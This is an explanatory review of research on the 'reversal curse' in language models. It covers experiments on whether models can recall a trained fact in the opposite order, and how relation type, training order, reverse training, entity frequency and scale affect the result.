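# When Language Models Can Reverse a Learned Fact: The Limits of the Reversal Curse Across Relations, Entity Frequency and Scale

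## What is the reversal curse, and what would count as an exception to it?

The reversal curse occurs when a language model trained on a fact in one order fails to produce the first entity when given the second. Suppose a model's training text contains "Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space" but never states the fact in reverse. The model may then answer "Who was Valentina Tereshkova?" correctly but fail on "Who was the first woman to travel to space?" *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) named the effect and introduced its standard test. Within days, *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2023) reported the same failure in models trained from scratch on invented biographies.

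The reversal curse has exceptions, some of them large. To tell which correct answers count as exceptions, we need to know how language models learn facts.

### Why word order matters in training

The curse concerns autoregressive models, which learn to predict each next token (a word or a piece of a word) from the tokens before it. Such a model breaks the probability of a text into a chain:

p(x₁, x₂, x₃, …) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …

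At every position in a text, the model assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training adjusts the model's weights to raise the probability of the token that did come next. When the text reads "A is B", this adjustment raises the probability of B given A. It doesn't directly raise the probability of A given B, because the model predicts A before B appears.

*Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a very simple model that reads one token and predicts the next. In its most basic version, the model's weights form a table, and the entry in row i, column j measures how strongly token i predicts token j. Training on the pair (i, j) raises that entry but doesn't change the entry in row j, column i. Real networks share weights among many tokens, so training in one direction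 could in principle affect the other, but one has to test whether it helps.

### Facts, relations and valid inverses

In this literature, a fact is a relation between two entities. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) writes it as aRb, where R is the set of pairs ⟨a, b⟩ for which the statement is true. The inverse relation, R⁻¹, holds from b to a whenever R holds from a to b. For example, "child of" is the inverse of "parent of". A relation that is its own inverse, such as "married to", is called symmetric. In a one-to-many relation, one entity can be correctly paired with several others, as a city is with the people born there.

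A forward question gives the entity that came first in the training text and asks for the one that came second, while a reverse question gives the second and asks for the first. For the Tereshkova sentence, "Who was the first woman to travel to space?" is a reverse question. If the sentence had read "The first woman to travel to space was Valentina Tereshkova", the same question would be a forward one. A question's direction therefore depends on the order of the entities in the text the model learned from.

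The shorthand "A is B, therefore B is A" can also mislead. Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, warn that swapping the two entities does not always give a valid inverse, and that a test that only swaps them may measure "over-reversal" instead. Zhu and colleagues point out that a training method that treated both directions alike would learn "tall is John" from "John is tall". It is therefore correct for a model not to reverse some statements. A fair test needs a reverse question whose answer follows from the fact, which is easiest to arrange when the description picks out exactly one person, as "the first woman to travel to space" does.

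### The founding experiment

In Experiment 1, Berglund and colleagues met that requirement with invented celebrities. They had GPT-4 write pairs of names and descriptions, such as Daphne Barrington and "the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and randomly sorted the pairs into three subsets of 30 facts. One subset always put the name first, another always put the description first, and the third stated each fact in both orders, in separate documents. Each fact had 30 paraphrases per order, giving 900 documents for each one-order subset and 1,800 for the third.

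The researchers included the two-order subset so that the models could learn that facts of this kind appear in both orders, and apply that pattern to the other 60. They did not test the models on this subset.

They then finetuned GPT-3 on the whole set, which means that they continued the training of an already trained model on this new text. Afterwards they gave it questions and sentence openings that it had not seen, and took its single most likely answer. An answer scored only if it matched the expected name or description exactly. The largest version, GPT-3-175B, got these average accuracies:

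| Order in the training text | Forward questions | Reverse questions |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

Part of the gap between 50.0% and 96.7% comes from the scoring, since a model can reproduce a name word for word more easily than a long description. The results in the right-hand column are harder to dismiss. Berglund and colleagues found the same pattern with other training settings, with Llama-7b (a model from Meta), and with a larger dataset of 40,000 documents.

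Exact match could still miss a weak link from description to name, one that raises the name's probability without making it the model's top answer. To check for this, the researchers gave the finetuned models the description of each name-first celebrity and compared the log-probability of the correct name with that of a random wrong name from the same dataset. Across twelve training runs, three at each of four model sizes, neither of two statistical tests found a significant difference in any run. In eleven of the twelve, the random name had a slightly higher log-probability on average. I would not make much of that lead, but a weak link would be expected to favor the correct name.

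Experiment 3 showed the same asymmetry in instructions. Llama-1 models trained on "Answer <question> with <answer>" scored above 80% on held-out questions, while those trained on "Answer with <answer> when you see <question>" scored below 7%.

Berglund and colleagues argue that the reversal curse is a failure to predict text well, though they concede that language models aren't trained to draw logical conclusions and that a model could have inferred the reversed fact without its outputs showing it. People vary the order of their sentences, so once "Daphne Barrington is the director of…" has appeared in a body of text, the reversed sentence is more likely to appear there than the same description with some other name. A good predictor of text would therefore raise the correct name's probability at least a little. The comparison with random names showed no such increase.

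The reversal curse also appears in models newer than GPT-3. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) finetuned Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on the same celebrities and again got near-zero accuracy on reversals. Jeon and colleagues finetuned three recent autoregressive models on facts stated in only one direction, about parents and children, people and descriptions, and a set of general facts. Their newest model, Qwen-3.5-4B, scored between 81.3% and 100% on forward questions but never above 3% on reverse ones. The highest reverse score among the three was 15.9%, by Llama-3.1-8B on parents and children.

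### The first exception: facts in the prompt

The reversal curse concerns facts that a model learned in training, and it mostly disappears when the fact is in the prompt. Berglund and colleagues gave GPT-3 three worked examples, then a statement in one order, and asked for it in the other order. Across four model sizes and both orders, accuracy was 100% in seven of the eight cases and 96.67% in the eighth.

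Lampinen and colleagues made the task harder by placing the entire celebrity dataset in the prompt, and Gemini still reversed the facts almost perfectly. Putting the facts in the prompt helped less when they contained nonsense words, as in reversing "femp are more dangerous than glon" to "glon are less dangerous than femp", but it still worked better than finetuning. One explanation they offer is that nonsense words interfere with the model's reasoning over a long prompt.

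So these models can work out the inverse of a statement, but they can't retrieve a fact stored in their weights when given its second entity. Jeon and colleagues rightly insist on keeping the two cases apart, because reversing a sentence in the prompt doesn't show that a model can reverse one it read in training. The open question is about recall, which means producing an answer from the weights without being shown it.

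### Four routes to a correct reversed answer

The evidence seems to conflict. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5 on facts drawn from Wikipedia, with no reasoning before the answer. Among facts the model could reproduce in something like their original context, it recalled 82.9% when asked in the forward direction and 74% in reverse. That gap is far smaller than the collapse in Experiment 1. Both results can be right, because a model can reach a correct reversed answer in at least four ways, and the two studies ruled out different ones.

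The dullest is two-order exposure. If the training text stated the fact both ways round, the supposed reverse question matches one of those statements and the model has nothing to reverse. Allen-Zhu and Li asked their models to find a person from that person's attributes, a task they call inverse search, and the models failed regardless of size, amount of data or training method unless the data already presented the knowledge in the inverse order. Real text often does. Berglund and colleagues point out that both orders of a fact will often occur within a single document, which makes famous facts a poor place to look for reversal proper. (They ran a separate test on real celebrities and their parents, and called its conclusions tentative because nobody outside OpenAI knew what GPT-4 had read.)

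A model could instead have learned an inverse rule, which would let it reverse a new fact it has seen in only one order. In the strict test of this, from Zhu and colleagues, a model trains on many pairs in both orders, such as "x is the author of y" and "y is written by x", and on one more pair in the first order only. It is then given the book from that pair and asked for the author. GPT-3 had a similar chance to learn a rule from the two-order subset in Experiment 1, but this didn't help. That result doesn't settle whether such a rule can be learned. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) report that a one-billion-parameter model reached a 50% success rate on reversal tasks when they changed the training data recipe, compared with almost zero when it trained on forward facts only.

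Recognition is an easier test because the prompt shows the correct answer, usually among wrong ones, and the model only has to pick it. In *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024) finetuned Llama-3-8B on facts that put the name before the description, then prompted it with the descriptions. The model scored 2.7% on a measure of word overlap when it had to supply the name itself, but it picked the right name 78.3% of the time when given four options (chance is 25%).

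The last route is to search through forward facts. Asked for the first woman in space, a model could list some women who have flown there, recall what it knows about each, and stop at the one who fits the description. Each step uses facts in the direction the model learned them. The model has to do this search before its final answer, in text or hidden tokens that researchers call thinking. Calderon and colleagues found that thinking cut GPT-5's gap between forward and reverse questions from 9 points to 2. They believe thinking mostly helps a model recall the one fact it already holds, rather than search through several, but a narrower gap is compatible with either explanation.

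These four are not the only possibilities. Lampinen and colleagues also built a large web of linked facts about made-up categories, and finetuning alone produced some reversals above chance there. They suggest that neighbouring facts helped. A model trained on "birds include eagles" may get to "eagles are a type of bird" because it was also trained on the fact that eagles have wings. This is closest to a search through forward facts, but it may involve only association and no search.

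A correct answer alone isn't enough to tell how the model reached it. The model could produce "Valentina Tereshkova" because its training text stated the fact in the other order, or by applying a rule, choosing from a list of options in the prompt, or working through a few hundred tokens of trial and error. Allen-Zhu and Li complain that, for models trained on internet text in general, one can't tell whether the model deduced an answer or had already seen an equivalent question. To identify how the model got its answer, an experimenter has to rule out the alternatives. Using invented facts stated in only one order rules out exposure to the other order. Asking open questions rules out recognizing the answer in a list, and requiring an immediate answer rules out any search that the model would have to write down. Experiment 1 did all of this, which left applying an inverse rule as the main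 remaining way to answer correctly. Calderon and colleagues also used open questions and immediate answers, but they took their facts from Wikipedia, so exposure to both orders could still explain the 74%.

### What the measures can and can't detect

Researchers mostly use three measures, which test different things. Exact match tests recall by checking whether the model produces the right words, so it misses associations too weak to produce the correct answer. Comparing the likelihood of the correct name with that of a random name can detect weaker associations, but a positive result would not mean that the model could answer the question. Multiple choice tests recognition if the options are in the prompt.

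That proviso matters because Lampinen and colleagues use the label differently. They compare the likelihoods the model assigns to four candidate answers, without showing it the list. Guessing would score about 25%, but their finetuned model scored close to zero because it always favoured names that had come at the end of a training sentence, whatever description it was given. A score that low partly depends on which wrong names were offered, so it is not a reliable measure of how strongly the model links the description to the correct name.

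A wrong answer to a reverse question is also ambiguous, because the model may never have learned the fact in either direction. Calderon and colleagues therefore first check whether the model has encoded the fact. They give it the original passage, cut off just before the second entity, and have it either continue the text or answer a forward question placed at the end. They sample eight responses to each task and count the fact as encoded if more than half of the gradable responses to at least one task are correct. Only failures on encoded facts then count as evidence of a reversal problem. The forward questions in Experiment 1 are a rougher version of this check. They make the description-first result the clearer of the two, because the model answered 96.7% of those forward questions correctly but only 0.1% of the reverse ones.

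## Does reversal succeed when the training text states the fact in both orders?

Reversal usually succeeds when the training text states the fact in both orders. In controlled experiments, adding the other order has raised accuracy on reverse questions from zero to nearly 100%. However, a model can still learn only one direction from a text that mentions the two entities in both orders, because the result depends on which entity the model has to predict and on the context available when it predicts it.

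### What a training step changes

Take the sentence "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and call the name A and the rest of the sentence B. Training lowers a quantity called the loss, which is large when the model gave the actual next tokens a low probability. For this sentence the loss has two parts:

loss = −log p(A) − log p(B | A)

Training shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. When a sentence gives the name A before the description B, its loss contains no term for p(A | B), so nothing in the loss pushes that probability up. A sentence that gives the description first has the loss −log p(B) − log p(A | B), which includes that term.

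By Bayes' rule, p(A | B) is proportional to p(A) · p(B | A), so in a sense the model's forward probabilities already imply which name A best fits a description B. But to use them, the model would have to compare p(B | A) across every name it might give, and ordinary training doesn't teach it to do that while predicting a single token.

An update from training on one direction mostly doesn't carry over to the other, although shared weights could allow it. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse et al., 2023) suggests why. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, representing the tokens it has already read starting from the lower layers and working out the details of the next token in the upper ones. When a training sentence opens with "George Washington", the model handles the name in its lower layers. To complete "The first President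 of the United States was", it must represent the name in its upper layers. Those layers have separate weights, so a change to one representation doesn't directly change the other.

The researchers proposed this mechanism to explain a pattern in their data. An influence function estimates, without retraining the model, how much an extra training example would change the probability of a particular output. For the Washington prompt, the most influential training passages consistently put the office before the name. The researchers then wrote test passages about an invented fact, that the first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff. Passages that put the name last had high influence even when reworded. Influence was lower when the name came first, and deleting the office from those passages did not lower it further. The remaining influence therefore came from the name alone,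 and the model would learn nothing from such a passage about who held the office.

Similarly, putting the Mandarin before the English cut a passage's influence on English-to-Mandarin translation, typically by a factor of ten or more. In one of the milder cases, influence dropped from 0.116 to 0.030, while the Mandarin text alone scored 0.020.

Influence functions only approximate what happens close to the model's final weights, and Grosse and colleagues allow that full training could transfer facts between word orders in ways their method misses. Experiment 1 makes that less likely, because it used real training and also found no transfer. Berglund and colleagues read the influence results as predicting this outcome.

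### Which texts supply the other order

Ordinary prose seems to state facts in both orders routinely. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model that has read "Paris is the capital of France". It can't name the capital of France unless it has also read text in which "France" comes before "Paris", such as a sentence that begins "As the capital of France, Paris has". A profile of Daphne Barrington might also give both orders by introducing her as the director of a film, then continuing, "As its director, Barrington later…"

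But when the model reaches that second "Barrington", the name has already appeared a few words earlier, and copying it is easier than learning to retrieve it from the film. Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments suggest that this matters a lot.

The researchers trained models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography gave a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and employer's city in six sentences, and the person's name always came first. The researchers also trained the models on reverse questions, with answers, for half of the people, then asked the same kinds of question about the other half. Even after this practice, the models scored close to zero when given all six attributes and asked only for a first name.

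In one version of the biographies, every sentence began with the person's full name, the sentences were shuffled, and each person had five differently worded entries. "Anya Briar Forger" therefore appeared many times after her birth date, her university and her employer, but accuracy on reverse questions was still near zero. Accuracy improved only in versions where at least one attribute came before the *first* appearance of the name, because the researchers had moved the name to the second sentence, the third, or the end.

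Copying would explain the difference. If the name has already appeared in the text, the model can copy it; otherwise, it has to predict the name from the attributes. On this reading, a news item that opens with "The director of 'A Journey Through Time'" and then names her does more to teach the model to produce her name from that description than a long profile that repeats her name in every paragraph. This inference comes from very uniform synthetic text and may hold less consistently for natural documents.

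The text of novels is plentiful, but the sentences nearly always appear in the same order. When Allen-Zhu and Li gave GPT-4 a sentence from *Pride and Prejudice* in 2023, it produced the next sentence 65.9% of the time and the preceding one 0.8% of the time. They couldn't inspect GPT-4's training data, so they offer this only as an illustration, but it suggests that repeating text in one order doesn't make up for the lack of the other order.

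Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, compared one-order and two-order facts within the same small models, trained from scratch on family relations stated in one order and jobs stated in both ("chef is the job of A" and "A's job is chef"). Forward and reverse accuracy were nearly identical for jobs, but reverse accuracy was far lower for family relations. However, jobs may simply be easier to learn, since they came from a list of 300 occupations, while the names came from about a million possible combinations.

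### Adding the other order mechanically

Golovneva and colleagues avoid that problem by keeping the facts the same and changing only the training. Their method, reverse training, gives the model each text twice, once as written and once backwards. They point out that the probability of a text can be factored token by token in either direction, so a model can learn from both.

Reversing every word would turn "Daphne Barrington" into "Barrington Daphne", so two of the variants keep some words in their normal order. One keeps entity names intact. The other cuts the text into random segments and reverses the order of the segments, but not the words within them. The table shows the results on reverse questions. The first three rows use random segments of up to 25 tokens, and the last two use mostly word reversal, with some entity-preserving reversal.

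| Reverse question | Model | Standard training | Reverse training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full name, given all six biographical details | Small GPT-2-style model | 0.0% | 99.8% |
| Name of an invented celebrity, given the description | Llama-2 7B | 0.0% | 99.0% |
| Description of an invented celebrity, given the name | Llama-2 7B | 4.0% | 70.0% |
| Real celebrity, given a parent (one try) | 1.4-billion-parameter model | 0.9% | 3.6% |
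| Real celebrity, given a parent (best of ten tries) | 1.4-billion-parameter model | 3.9% | 10.4% |

The first three rows are among the clearest results in this field. The reversed text isn't grammatical English, yet the models could use what they learned from it to answer normal questions.

The real-celebrity results are much weaker, though still an improvement. Both models in those rows processed 2 trillion tokens, but the reverse-trained one read 1 trillion in each direction while the standard one read all 2 trillion forwards. The standard model found the answer in only 3.9% of cases with ten tries, even on the easier question of who a celebrity's parent is. A model this small had probably not learned most of these facts in either direction, so reverse training could help only a little.

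Reverse training also has to cover the fact in question. Golovneva and colleagues took a model that had gone through reverse training on general text and finetuned it on invented celebrities in the ordinary way. Its accuracy on reverse questions was 0.0% for names and 0.3% for descriptions. A trillion tokens of backwards text had not taught it to reverse a new fact. (Whether models can learn to do so from other facts stated both ways is a separate question, which a later section takes up.)

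The models' gains were narrow in other ways too. In the biography experiment, the entity-preserving variant recovered 99.0% of full names but only 0.3% of last names when the question asked for only the last name. Reversing the order of all the words recovered 99.3% of last names but no full names. Each model could begin its answer only with the part of the name that came first in its reversed training text.

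The cue also had to resemble the training text. Given only a birth date, even the models trained on random segments found 0.0% of the full names. The dataset's 100,000 people share 67,200 possible birth dates, so a date doesn't always identify one person, but a model that remembered one person for every date would still be right about half the time. Golovneva and colleagues attribute the failure to the name's position. It comes near the end of a reversed biography, so the model ties it to all the attributes jointly and can't retrieve it from just one.

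### One memory or two?

This narrow success leaves unclear what the model has learned. It might store the fact once and retrieve it in either direction, or it might have memorized the two orders as separate facts. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, looked for evidence inside the models.

They compared ordinary next-token training with two methods that hide words and train the model to restore them. In masked language modelling, the model uses the words on both sides of a blank, so it is not autoregressive and serves here only as a comparison. The second method trains a left-to-right model to predict a complete passage from a preceding copy with some words blanked out.

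The researchers write a fact as "A > B" and its reverse as "B < A". Their training sets included many facts in both orders, but the test facts only as "A > B". Training could still blank out A, as in "___ > B", and make the model predict it from B. A reversed statement normally supplies both the reversed wording and the need to predict A from B alone, and this setup separates the two.

They used four benchmarks. Simple Reversal, which comes from *Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025), has 1,000 entities and 20 relations, and withholds the reverse of 200 facts for testing. The other three are comparisons between nonsense words, the invented celebrities from Experiment 1, and a hierarchy of made-up categories. Ordinary next-token training scored near zero on the reverse questions. The two methods with blanks did much better, except when the researchers never blanked out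 A:

| Benchmark | Masked language modelling | Left-to-right with blanks | A never blanked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Reversal | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Nonsense words | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

The hierarchy is missing because this last test isn't well defined for it. The first two columns don't show which method is better, because in the lower two rows they come from different models, BERT-Large with 340 million parameters and Gemma-3 with 4 billion.

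The zeros are more informative. In the left-to-right version, the model still had to produce A when it predicted the complete passage, but A was always visible in the blanked-out copy just before it. Predicting a name that was already visible did not help with reversal. The biographies that repeated the name in every sentence had the same problem.

In a further test, Coda-Forno and colleagues trained a masked model on "A > B", masking everything except B at some point during training. B was visible at every training step and the model needed it to predict A, yet the model scored 0% on the forward question, which requires producing B when given A. So a model learns to produce the words it has had to predict, and this matters more than the direction of reading. Seeing a word only as context doesn't make it available as an answer.

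To see how the models stored the facts, Coda-Forno and colleagues compared the models' internal states just before answering a forward question and its reverse. The two states were far apart. That alone is weak evidence, since a model about to output a name should be in a different state from one about to output a description. But if the model stored a fact and its reverse as a single record, one would still expect their states to be closer than those of two unrelated facts, and the researchers did not find this.

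They then tested whether the model's state differs in a consistent way between a fact and its reverse. They subtracted the state for the reverse from the state for the fact, did the same for pairs of different facts, and trained a simple linear classifier to distinguish the two kinds of difference. For the left-to-right model, the classifier couldn't distinguish reversals from pairs of unrelated facts. For the masked model, it mostly confused reversals with pairs of different facts about the same entity. They conclude that the models store the two directions as separate entries.

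That conclusion is plausible but not secure, because a linear classifier would miss a more complicated mapping between the two directions, as the researchers acknowledge. Their two analyses also disagree on a secondary point, namely which model groups facts by entity more strongly. The distances suggest the left-to-right model, while the classifier suggests the masked model.

Calling this "two memories" also understates what the models did. They had never seen "B < A" for the test facts, so they must have learned from other facts how the two symbols relate. They also hadn't merely learned to associate A with B, because prompting them with the false frame "B > ___" never produced A on the two benchmarks where the researchers tried it. The researchers grant that, judging by behavior alone, one could call this generalization.

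These models may generalize over wording but not over direction. Once a model has learned to predict A from B in one wording, it can answer a question phrased differently, but learning only to predict B from A doesn't help. If the model really does store the two directions as separate entries, one could also change without the other. A model that learned from new text that a company had changed its director might give the new name when asked about the company, and still describe the old director as holding the job.

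### How many reversed statements are enough?

None of these experiments varied how many times the training text stated the tested fact in reverse, so they don't show how many reverse statements a model needs. Zhu, Liu and colleagues plot accuracy against the amount of training data that states facts in both orders, but that data covers other facts, and the model is given the tested fact in its prompt.

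The closest evidence is on how much repetition models need to answer forward questions. Allen-Zhu and Li report that models trained on a single biography per person, then finetuned on questions, answered 9.7% of forward questions correctly. With five reworded and shuffled biographies per person, they answered over 96.6%. If a model learns each direction separately, the reverse direction probably needs similar variety, and one mention in the other order would often be too little. The amount needed also depends on how the model is trained. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed the questions in with the biographies from the start of training, a single biography per person was enough for over 85%.

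The high scores for reverse training come from the upper end of this range, since Golovneva and colleagues also used five biographies per person and trained on them many times. Accuracy on the reverse questions about real celebrities was still rising when training stopped, so more exposure would probably have helped. However, they did not count how often each parent's name came before the celebrity's in the training text.

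## Why do questions about well-known people and places reverse better?

The most likely reason is that people write so much about well-known people and places that many facts about them appear in both orders. Nobody has shown this directly. That would require counting how often a model's training text states each fact in each order, and researchers have mostly used rougher measures, such as how famous the entities are or how often their names occur. Those measures don't rule out other explanations. An obscure name may be a poor cue, or models may favor sentences that begin with the famous person or place.

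### Tom Cruise's mother

In 2023, Berglund and colleagues followed their work on invented celebrities with a test on real ones. They asked GPT-4 for the mother and father of each of the 1,000 most popular celebrities on the film database IMDb. It named the parent 79% of the time, which gave them 1,573 pairs of child and parent. When they then gave GPT-4 each parent and asked for a child, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but couldn't name Cruise as her son.

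The scoring behind the 33% was fairly generous. Some parents have several children, so GPT-4 might correctly name a celebrity's sibling. The researchers therefore asked each question ten times and counted a success if at least one answer was the celebrity. They also report a score of 28%, in the caption of a chart that averages ten answers for GPT-3.5, so the lower figure is probably an average too. (The news site The Decoder reports that the team found 519 facts the model could reproduce in only one direction. But 519 is 33% of 1,573, so it looks more like the number of successes. A 33% success rate would leave about 1,050 failures.)

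The researchers kept only the pairs for which GPT-4 had already named the parent, but this selection doesn't explain the drop from 79% to 33%. If GPT-4 can name someone's mother, its training text probably contained more about that family than about most, so the selected pairs should be easier to reverse than the ones the researchers dropped. Without the selection, the reverse score would probably have been lower. The selection does make it unfair to compare the two directions within the list, where the score on parents is 100% by construction, and the researchers left GPT-4's bars out of their chart for this reason.

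A bigger worry is that the prompt may have encouraged GPT-4 to decline questions about obscure people, which would lower its score on the reverse questions far more than on the forward ones. Before each question, GPT-4 saw three worked examples. Two answered questions about Barack Obama and Elon Musk, but the third asked for the mother of Kathy Pratt, a much less familiar name, and gave the answer "I don't know." Berglund and colleagues acknowledge that a slightly different prompt might raise the score. They also suspected that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 not to reveal information about individuals, so they repeated the test on Llama-1 models, which had no such training. The prompt for those models included an answered question about a celebrity's parent, with Jennifer Lawrence as the child of Karen Lawrence. All the models were still much better at naming the parent than the child.

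A more basic problem is that every forward question started from a celebrity, while the reverse questions started from people often known only as a celebrity's parent. Owain Evans, who managed the project, told The Decoder that the training text probably describes Pfeiffer as Cruise's mother far more often than Cruise as her son. That is plausible, but the researchers hadn't seen the text. GPT-4 would also have failed if the text had used both orders but the name "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" had been a poor cue.

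### The long-tail argument

Evans's explanation is part of a more general argument that Golovneva and colleagues base on Zipf's law. The law states that in large collections of text, a few items occur very often and most occur rarely. In its simplest form, an item's frequency is proportional to 1 divided by its rank, so the thousandth most common item occurs a thousandth as often as the most common one. They argue that text from the internet probably contains the most common facts in both directions, but mentions many others only once, and therefore in only one direction.

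A simple calculation shows how much repetition could matter. Suppose the training text states a fact n times, and each statement independently has a probability q of using the less common order. The chance that this order never appears is

(1 − q)ⁿ

If q is 10%, the chance that the less common order never appears is 73% for a fact stated three times and 4% for a fact stated 30 times. If q is only 1%, the chance is still 74% after 30 statements. Real statements aren't independent, because web pages copy one another, so the true chance is probably higher.

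So it isn't enough for one of the two entities to be famous. Golovneva and colleagues point out that a common entity can be linked to rare ones, such as a celebrity's parents. Cruise's name appears in a great deal of text, but only a small part of it mentions his mother, and an even smaller part is likely to name her before him.

As with *Pride and Prejudice*, fame doesn't help much when a text always appears in the same order. In March 2024, Golovneva and colleagues asked GPT-4 which line of the US national anthem follows "Gave proof through the night that our flag was still there", and it answered correctly. When they gave it the next line and asked which line came before, it answered incorrectly, as did Llama-2 Chat. This is a single example, but few texts are better known, so rarity is unlikely to explain the failure.

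There is better evidence that models learn rare facts poorly in the first place. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the training documents that mention both the entity in a question and the entity in its answer. Accuracy rose strongly with that count, in models of up to 176 billion parameters, and the researchers present evidence that the relationship is causal. Their count is closer to n in the formula than a count of either name alone, because it includes only documents in which the fact could appear, but it doesn't record which entity came first.

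In *Head-to-Tail*, Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023) sorted entities by popularity and found that accuracy fell from the most popular group to the least. But among academics, GPT-4 scored only 16% even on the most popular group. An academic can be among the best known in their field and still appear rarely in the training text.

### Counting names in the training text

In *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?*, He, He and colleagues (2025) measured how often entities appear in training data instead of using fame as a proxy. They mainly tested OLMo2, a family of models whose developer, the research institute Ai2, publishes its training data. They searched a version of that data, an 11-terabyte corpus called Dolma, and counted every occurrence of all the listed names for each entity in Wikidata5M, a large database of facts. About two-thirds of the English named entities occurred fewer than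 1,000 times, and about 5% occurred more than 100,000 times.

The counts are imperfect because a text search can't distinguish between people who share a name, but they are still a more direct measure than the usual substitutes. He and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.29, on a logarithmic scale, between their counts and the number of times each entity appears in Wikidata's facts. A poor substitute may be one reason research on popularity gives mixed results. In *Beyond Questions* (2026), which measures popularity by the number of Wikidata statements about an entity, DeepSeek V3.2 recovered 35.4% of the expected facts about the least popular entities and 47.2% about the most popular, while Llama 4 Scout stayed near 9% at every level of popularity.

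For the main test, He and colleagues chose four symmetric relations: being married, being siblings, being twin towns and sharing a border. With a symmetric relation, one can swap the two names without changing any other word. If they had compared "employs" with "is employed by", a difference might have come from the wording.

They then took pairs in which one entity had at least 100,000 mentions and the other had far fewer. For each order of the names, they tested the fact both as a yes-or-no question ("Is X married to Y?") and as a statement to label "true" or "false". They tried up to six names for each entity, giving up to 36 versions of each prompt, and counted the fact as recognized if the model accepted any of them. This tests recognition, since both names are in the prompt. The table shows the percentage of facts that OLMo2-32B accepted in question form.

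| Mentions of the rarer entity | Married, frequent name first | Married, rarer name first | Siblings, frequent name first | Siblings, rarer name first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 | 70.9% | 45.0% | 78.6% | 67.5% |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 76.8% | 58.9% | 84.4% | 79.6% |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 75.2% | 66.2% | 84.3% | 83.6% |

The model accepted more facts when the more common name came first, and the gap shrank as the rarer name became more common. The gap fell from 25.9 percentage points to 9.0 for married couples, and from 11.1 to 0.7 for siblings.

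He and colleagues checked these differences with McNemar's test, which looks only at pairs that the model accepted in one order and not the other. If it accepted N₁ pairs only with the frequent name first and N₂ pairs only with the rarer name first, the test statistic is

χ² = (N₁ − N₂)² / (N₁ + N₂)

This is large when most of the disagreements go the same way. All the differences in the table are highly significant except the last one for siblings.

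In a second set of pairs, the database listed the rarer entity first. The model again did better with the more frequent name first. For couples in the rarest band, it accepted 66.4% in that order and 42.1% in the database's order. So its preference follows how often the names occur, not how the database orders them. The second set may partly repeat the first, though, because the database probably lists many sibling pairs in both directions. The two sets contain 1,707 and 1,711 sibling pairs in the rarest band, and their results are nearly identical once the orders are matched. He and colleagues say that the sets don't overlap, because the database usually records each fact in only one direction.

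The comparison between two frequent names could miss a directional asymmetry, because the researchers didn't sort these pairs by which entity was more frequent. When both names had more than 100,000 mentions, OLMo2-32B accepted 66.6% of the marriages in the database's order and 67.3% in the reverse order. The researchers found no significant difference for any of the four relations, and conclude that there is no clear directional asymmetry when both entities are frequent. But the database may list either spouse first, so a strong preference for the more famous one could cancel out across couples. And if the database lists a couple both ways, the two scores for that couple must be equal on average. The narrowing gap in the table is better evidence that the asymmetry fades, because there the researchers kept track of which name was more frequent.

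### Other models, and the case of borders

He and colleagues also tested a smaller OLMo2 model, along with Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose developers don't publish their training data. They assumed that names common in Dolma would also be common in that data. The table below covers pairs in the rarest band. Each cell gives the percentage of facts that a model accepted in question form when the frequent name came first, followed by the percentage when the rarer name came first.

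| Model | Married | Siblings | Sharing a border |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-32B | 70.9 / 45.0 | 78.6 / 67.5 | 14.7 / 14.1 |
| OLMo2-13B | 33.7 / 14.6 | 40.8 / 37.4 | 3.1 / 2.2 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 73.7 / 55.4 | 88.4 / 69.2 | 41.2 / 46.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32.0 / 22.1 | 58.2 / 44.9 | 4.8 / 5.7 |

For people, all four models did better with the frequent name first. For borders, OLMo2-32B did not do significantly better with either order across more than 12,000 pairs, while Llama and Qwen did slightly but significantly better with the rarer name first. This advantage for the rarer-first order also appeared in the second set of pairs and in the true-or-false version. It mostly disappeared in the middle band, where the rarer place had between 1,000 and 10,000 mentions.

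He and colleagues describe borders as a harder relation to model, which could explain low scores but not why models do better in the other order. The reason may be that descriptions of small districts often list their larger neighbors, while a description of a large region can't list every small place next to it. Text about borders would then tend to name the rarer place first, unlike text about celebrities and their relatives. He and colleagues didn't count such sentences, so this is speculative. If it is right, models follow the order in which people usually state a particular kind of fact, and fame matters because it often determines that order.

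### Does "yes" mean that the model knows the fact?

He and colleagues describe no test with false statements. Every fact they put to the models was true, so a model that answered "yes" to everything would have scored 100%. They also counted a fact as recognized if any of 36 prompts got a "yes", which makes the problem worse. If each prompt had an independent 5% chance of getting a mistaken "yes", a model would appear to recognize 84% of facts it knew nothing about. The actual prompts are too similar to be independent, so they would inflate the score by less than this.

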